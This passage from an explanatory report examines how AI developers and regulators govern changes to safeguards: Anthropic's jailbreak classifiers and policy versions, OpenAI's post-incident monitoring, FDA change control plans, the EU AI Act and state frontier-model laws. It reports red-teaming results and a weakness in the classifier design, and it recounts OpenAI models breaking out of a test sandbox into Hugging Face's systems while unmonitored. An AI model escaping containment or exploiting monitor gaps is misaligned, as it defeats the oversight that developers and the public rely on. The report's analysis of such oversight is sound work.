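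Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each reply together with its request. It more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased computation by 50%. The system that Anthropic announced in January 2026 therefore works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model already computes internally while it writes, so it adds almost no computation and can screen every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage that combines the probe with a larger classifier makes the final decision.

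This design adds little compute because few exchanges reach the second stage. As a hypothetical example, if the second stage uses half as much compute as the model itself and 2% of exchanges reach it, the average compute per exchange rises by 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%. Many false alarms from the first stage are acceptable because each leads only to a closer look. Anthropic reports a total compute overhead of about 1% for the real system and, in its technical paper, a more than 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the exchange classifier. In one month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

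A weakness of the design is that an attack the probe misses never reaches the second stage. Anthropic considers the probe harder to fool than a classifier that reads only text, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal numbers than over its words. But like the embedding-based classifiers described earlier, the probe probably needs retesting or retraining whenever the model changes.

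Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, in 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. That is a good result, but new attackers can find jailbreaks that thousands of hours of testing missed. In the first study of Constitutional Classifiers, 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a different version to a public challenge with eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to get answers to all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work each.

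Anthropic has since tried to make such testing less dependent on volunteers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with bounty programmes it ran between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to find jailbreaks in the chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants combined. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, though this is its own assessment. If the assessment is right, engineers could attack each retrained classifier before release instead of waiting for outsiders to find the weaknesses.

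### What the policy lets engineers change

The limits on the fast tier are looser than a tighten-only rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The specifics may change, provided that the measures stay equally or more robust over time. This could mean either a fixed minimum or a ratchet, where each update must be at least as robust as the last. With a fixed minimum, the January 2026 system could lose all its gains over the initial classifiers and still comply. A ratchet would prevent this, but Anthropic would have to show after every update that robustness had not fallen.

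Robustness is also harder to compare than lists of permissions. Before the 2025 release, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on stored attacks from earlier testing. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the attacks, while the previous system blocked 93.1%. This is a useful regression test, but a classifier can do well on old attacks and badly on new ones.

Some fast changes deliberately loosen safeguards. For example, staff can exempt a customer from the classifiers, which lets that customer get answers that are blocked for everyone else. The slow tier allowed such exemptions on the condition that Anthropic set criteria for these customers and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, protect equally well. An exemption is therefore a kind of pre-approved change, and its safety depends on how well Anthropic vets the customer.

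Most changes need no outside approval or advance public notice. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keeping its practices in line with its latest Risk Report, a public assessment that it issues every three to six months. If it deviates in a noteworthy way, it must record the deviation and generally report it in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. These rules let Anthropic add an urgent block quickly, but they also apply when it makes the classifiers more lenient, so outsiders might not learn of such a change until half a year later.

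### Five versions of the policy in under five months

Even the slow tier changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Five more took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the fifth being version 3.4. The table gives some of the changes.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers that level 3 security must withstand |
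| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy, and added Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.0 made the most important change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It is still required to delay, but only if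 it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

Some of the smaller changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Version 2.2 narrowed a security requirement in the same month that Anthropic published its report on the level 3 safeguards. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for AI research requires the pace of AI progress to double, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough. Anthropic said that this did not significantly alter the policy. But the policy notes that doubling the inputs to research need not double its output, so the company chose the interpretation under which its models would probably reach the threshold later.

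### Who approves the policy and who can check it

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, which gives the Trust less power than a veto would. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Outsiders can therefore see any weakening of the policy, but they are not guaranteed time to object before the change takes effect.

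The checks on Anthropic's compliance are somewhat stronger. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only when the Trust requests one, or when the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

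METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research, which a reader of the public report alone could hardly have established.

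Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended on anything removed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason concerns safety, so publishing everything might not be an improvement. The alternative is to give several independent reviewers the same access, so the public doesn't have to rely on one.

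Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a filing to the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. METR may not have influenced the decision, because Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might soon reach the threshold. A day before the new filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

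The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear what the policy now requires. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. On a narrow reading, no existing model is highly capable even though the threshold has been met, so heavily redacted reports do not need the compulsory outside review. On a broader reading, the review is required. Under the policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets such passages, so the company that wrote the rule also decides whether it applies.

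### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's slow tier is its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

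OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. The biggest change was to monitoring, which had previously focused on the work that OpenAI considered most dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

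Monitoring became compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the monitored activity. That is far more than the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, but OpenAI's investigators examine whole sequences of actions, and a missed attack could reach other companies' computers.

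The old framework had some force. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that it had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own announcement lists the incident first among the developments that made the work urgent. Because the incident and the pause were so close together, outsiders cannot tell how much of the pause was due to the written commitment.

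OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover the new safeguards, but does not appear to have published a rewritten version by late November 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name anyone who approved the changes. In July, it had said it would take its review of the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, states that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or release. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and the committee may oversee them. In August, OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations, but did not specify what they could see or stop.

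It is not entirely clear who looks after OpenAI's framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to change its safeguards in August before revising its published framework, because the changes restricted its own work and waiting would have been dangerous. The delay in revising the framework still matters, for the same reason as with the shop's one-refund-per-day rule. Until the slow tier includes the new monitoring, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has made a lasting commitment to it or may relax it once the incident gets less attention.

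### Can a developer bind itself?

Anthropic has two main arguments for a policy it can revise. First, the company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will reveal a dangerous capability or which protections will suffice. Early rules can work poorly. In 2024, for example, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Second, the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development, and the careful one will lose influence over the outcome.

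The second argument has some weight, but it only counts against unconditional promises, and Anthropic could have stated its conditions from the start. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by somebody who helped design these policies, points out that in a sense it did, because it had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post admits that it was easy to get a different impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also argues that the new policy's exact wording deserves less attention than usual because flexibility is its basic principle.

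His objection concerns the purpose of these policies. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first aim was to force developers to work urgently on protections, because they could not train the next model without them. That pressure is strongest when the deadline is near and the protections aren't ready, which is also when a company has most reason to rewrite the rule. Similarly, the rulebook in the Cournot experiment would not have deterred firms if they could have edited it in the round before a fine was due.

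Still, a company that rewrites its policy in public draws criticism and loses some trust among staff and customers. Both developers have also made sacrifices. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026 to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Amodei answered a critic's list of the company's failings, which included version 3.0, with a list of sacrifices the company had made, among them strict filtering of biological topics. These decisions are stronger evidence of good intentions than of a binding policy, because a company that delays training by choice can decide against a delay the following year.

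Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting stricter commitments take effect at once and requiring the Trust's consent and, say, 60 days' public notice for weaker ones. A mistaken commitment would then stay in force two months longer, which seems tolerable for a document that is supposed to change slowly. But the notice period would itself be part of the policy, so the board could delete it. To prevent that, somebody the developer cannot overrule has to enforce the rule. Amodei himself asked for this on 30 November, when he called for compulsory independent testing and for regulators with the power to block the training or release of a model.

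## Changes approved in advance: medical devices, the EU AI Act and frontier-model laws

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has the kind of power over medical software that Amodei wants regulators to have over frontier models. It must authorise most AI systems that read medical images before anyone can sell them, and a significant change to one normally needs a new application. That protects patients from untested updates but also delays good ones. The agency therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the tests they must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act contains a similar exception. The main laws on frontier models instead regulate what developers publish about their safeguards and largely let developers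 choose the safeguards themselves.

### What a manufacturer submits

Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what belongs in one:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. It says how often they will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will receive the same change.
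- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The agency's August 2025 reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. The guidance only makes recommendations, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA may seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires another submission, so a manufacturer can't respond to a failed test by lowering the pass mark.

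The plan belongs to the slow tier, and each update made under it belongs to the fast tier. Unlike a tighten-only rule, a plan can let an update permit more than before, because the reviewers have already approved the conditions for it. The shop's committee could likewise decide in advance that the agent may refund the full price of any item on the manufacturer's recall list, once a colleague has confirmed the entry. The committee would then not have to meet about the €250 heater.

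The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The agency will consider plans that let software update the model without human involvement, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

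### A feeding-tube detector on a new X-ray machine

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated the software for certain X-ray machines, and the manufacturer's plan allows two changes: retraining the model to find more of the misplaced tubes, and using the software with additional machines.

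The software's performance on a new machine must be statistically equivalent to its performance on the old ones. The example gives no figures, so suppose the plan allows a difference of up to five percentage points in sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes the software detects. The manufacturer collects 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes from the old machines and 400 from the new one. The software detects 360 of the first group (90%) and 356 of the second (89%). The 90% confidence interval for the difference, the usual choice for an equivalence test, runs from 4.6 points worse on the new machine to 2.6 points better. Both ends are within five points, so the update passes. A real protocol would set a similar limit for false alarms.

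With only 100 images from each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 8 points worse to 6 points better, and the update would fail. The manufacturer has to show that performance has stayed close enough, so it can't pass by running a test too small to detect a drop.

If the update fails, the protocol commits the manufacturer to recording the failure and withholding the change. The manufacturer may rerun the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded the wrong images, but a manufacturer could also use the exception to keep retesting until an update passes. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time, allowing one retest on fresh data raises the chance to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. The FDA doesn't see each result before release, so it relies on the manufacturer's records to judge whether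 a retest was justified.

In the FDA's example, the manufacturer uses the same X-rays to train the software to recognise a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not mention it. A listed change can also fall outside a plan if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it would also need a new submission.

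*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test.

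### Protection against gradual decline

The FDA guidance addresses the gradual drift described for VEPA by having manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. A device can still get worse under both comparisons. If each permits a loss of five points, a device that has improved by ten points could lose the whole gain through successive updates that each lose three.

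The law adds a second safeguard for 510(k), the route that most AI devices take to market. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A manufacturer therefore can't weaken a device through a series of updates and then use the weakened version as the standard for its next product. A modified version can become a standard only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

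Tests before release can't detect a decline in performance that begins afterwards, for example because a hospital's patients have changed. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor performance and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because no single reportable event occurs.

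### How many devices have a plan

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 authorisations from 1995 to June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied the 794 devices they identified from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

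Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, counted 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. The discrepancy may be partly due to the public records, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34. All three studies still found that only a small minority of devices have plans.

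The public descriptions of these plans are often incomplete. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans. The radiology preprint scored documentation on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. The average score was 5, with a range of 0 to 8. The public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or specify how much performance drift would lead the manufacturer to retrain the model.

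These scores cover only the public summaries, which omit confidential details that the FDA sees, so a device with a score of 0 may still have a thorough plan. But a hospital that buys the device has to rely on the summary, and it may not learn which changes to expect or how large a drop in performance the manufacturer would tolerate.

The low uptake has several possible explanations. Dabek and colleagues call it a "missed opportunity" and say the barriers are still unidentified. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses European law, notes that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them. Plans are also fairly new, and the 2025 figure for radiology suggests their use is growing. The counts don't measure how often manufacturers have used their plans or whether patients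 benefited.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers many more kinds of system, including software for hiring, education and credit decisions. For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The assessment establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

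A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

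The provider of a program that ranks job applications might document that it will retrain the model every month on new job advertisements, and that it will release a new version only if the ranking errors stay below a stated limit for both men and women. A retrained version that stayed below the limit would need no new assessment. If the provider started selling the program as a way to choose which employees to dismiss, the intended purpose would change, and the provider would have to repeat the assessment.

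This resembles the FDA's arrangement, except that the FDA reviews every plan itself. The EU Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the assessment themselves, so they can approve their own changes in advance. Medical devices generally need an assessment by an outside certification body.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also does not specify how much detail a description of pre-determined changes needs. A provider could write "We will retrain the model regularly to improve it", which would cover almost any change, but a regulator might reject that description after the provider had relied on it for years. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Makers of medical devices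 must also follow EU device law, which has its own rules on changes and uses concepts that do not match those of the AI Act. A proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to device law.

Providers have more time to resolve these questions than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian communications regulator, lists the current dates:

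- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

A transitional rule gives some providers a reason not to improve their systems. As Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* explains, high-risk systems already on the market are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The amendment left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. A provider that sold a hiring program before that date can stay exempt by leaving the program's design largely unchanged, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

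### What frontier-model laws fix and leave free

The high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses, while frontier-model laws apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however customers use them. The frontier-model laws deal mainly with the slow tier, which here is a written safety framework like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic's own policy requires the company to publish sooner, by the day the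 new version takes effect.

SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what the framework contains. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk for models, require particular safeguards or have an agency approve the framework. It doesn't require an outside audit either, although the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, close to the Californian law. It also relies on published frameworks and doesn't require an outside audit.

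The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers that sign it must assess their framework at least once a year and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five working days of confirming it. They have to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. These evaluators test the model but don't audit whether the company followed its framework.

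None of these rules requires a developer to report every change to its safeguards. Suppose a developer retrains its filter for dangerous chemistry questions. Under SB 53, it must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Retraining a filter outside the model probably doesn't count as either, though the developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework. The 30-day deadline doesn't apply because the framework hasn't changed. But if the developer promised in its framework that the filter would block a certain share of attacks, and the retrained filter no longer does, the developer is violating its framework and could face a civil penalty.

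The EU code comes closer to regulating the fast tier. For each model, the developer gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, new tools for the model or less effective safeguards. If the developer plans such a change, it must finish the update before releasing the change in the EU. A developer could make routine improvements to a filter without updating the report, but should have to do a new risk assessment before removing the filter.

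| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after changing the framework | 30 days to publish a material change, with reasons | Five working days to inform the AI Office |
| Outside check | Not required, but the developer must describe its use of third parties | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Routine change to a filter | No report | No report unless it materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable |

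A developer can also change its practice and leave its framework unchanged for a long time, as OpenAI apparently did after August 2026. California's deadline starts when a developer changes the document, so this delay does not by itself breach it. If a developer relaxes a safeguard that its framework describes only vaguely, the public may not find out.

### Could a regulator approve changes to a general-purpose model in advance?

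Approving changes to a medical device in advance depends on the device having a narrow purpose. A manufacturer can say what its feeding-tube detector should do, measure how well it performs and specify how large a drop in performance is acceptable. A developer that plans to "improve the model's programming skills" can't specify the effects as fully, because the same training may also make the model better at breaking into computers.

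Retraining can give even a narrow device an ability that nobody planned. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The manufacturer must make a new submission to add prediction to the device's approved uses. This requirement works for a hospital device because its approved uses largely determine how doctors use it, but a general-purpose model's new hacking skills are available to anyone who asks, whether or not the developer advertises them.

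Medical devices built on generative AI will be an early test of how widely advance approval of changes can be used. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, and most devices on the market use fixed algorithms whose logic people can examine. The agency published a discussion paper on generative devices in 2026. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the agency suggests retesting modified devices on benchmarks and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another. Open-ended answers have no simple pass mark, so manufacturers may want a language model to judge them. The FDA's guidance on plans for pre-approved changes sets no accuracy thresholds for such judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes that manufacturers who use a language model to select an update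 should also document an independent clinical evaluation.

Pre-approval looks more promising for the safeguards around a general-purpose model, which have a narrower job. Suppose a regulator let a developer retrain its chemical and biological weapons filters whenever it liked, on three conditions:

- the new filter blocks at least as many stored attacks as both the original and the latest version;
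- it wrongly blocks no more than 20% of a set of harmless but advanced biology questions;
- if it fails either test, the old filter stays in place.

These conditions would have stopped the retrained classifier in Anthropic's rapid-response experiment, which wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions. Anthropic could then have added harmless examples and trained another version in under an hour, though after a few attempts it would have needed new test questions. During an active attack, the regulator might prefer to accept the extra refusals for a week. A plan could allow this through a looser limit on wrongful refusals that expires automatically.

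Such a plan is harder to write for a filter than for a medical device because attackers adapt. X-ray images are not designed to defeat the software that reads them, so a good test set from last year may still be useful, but stored attacks on a filter soon go out of date. The plan would therefore have to specify both the score the filter must reach and how the developer will renew the tests. FDA protocols already include similar provisions for supplementing or replacing old patient data with newer data. For a filter, an outside team could write new attacks every month and keep them secret from the engineers.

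A company that builds on another company's model also has to deal with its supplier's changes. The provider of the hiring program may have documented all its own planned changes, but if it rents a language model and the supplier replaces the model without telling it, the program may start ranking applicants differently before the provider can test the new version. The provider would need a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version and to keep the old one available until the provider has tested its replacement.

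Somebody also has to approve the plan. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device, which gives manufacturers a reason to accept strict tests. California and New York have not given any agency this power over frontier models, so a developer there can publish a plan for its own updates and rewrite it when a test becomes inconvenient. The developer would have to explain a material change within 30 days, but could already be using the update by then.
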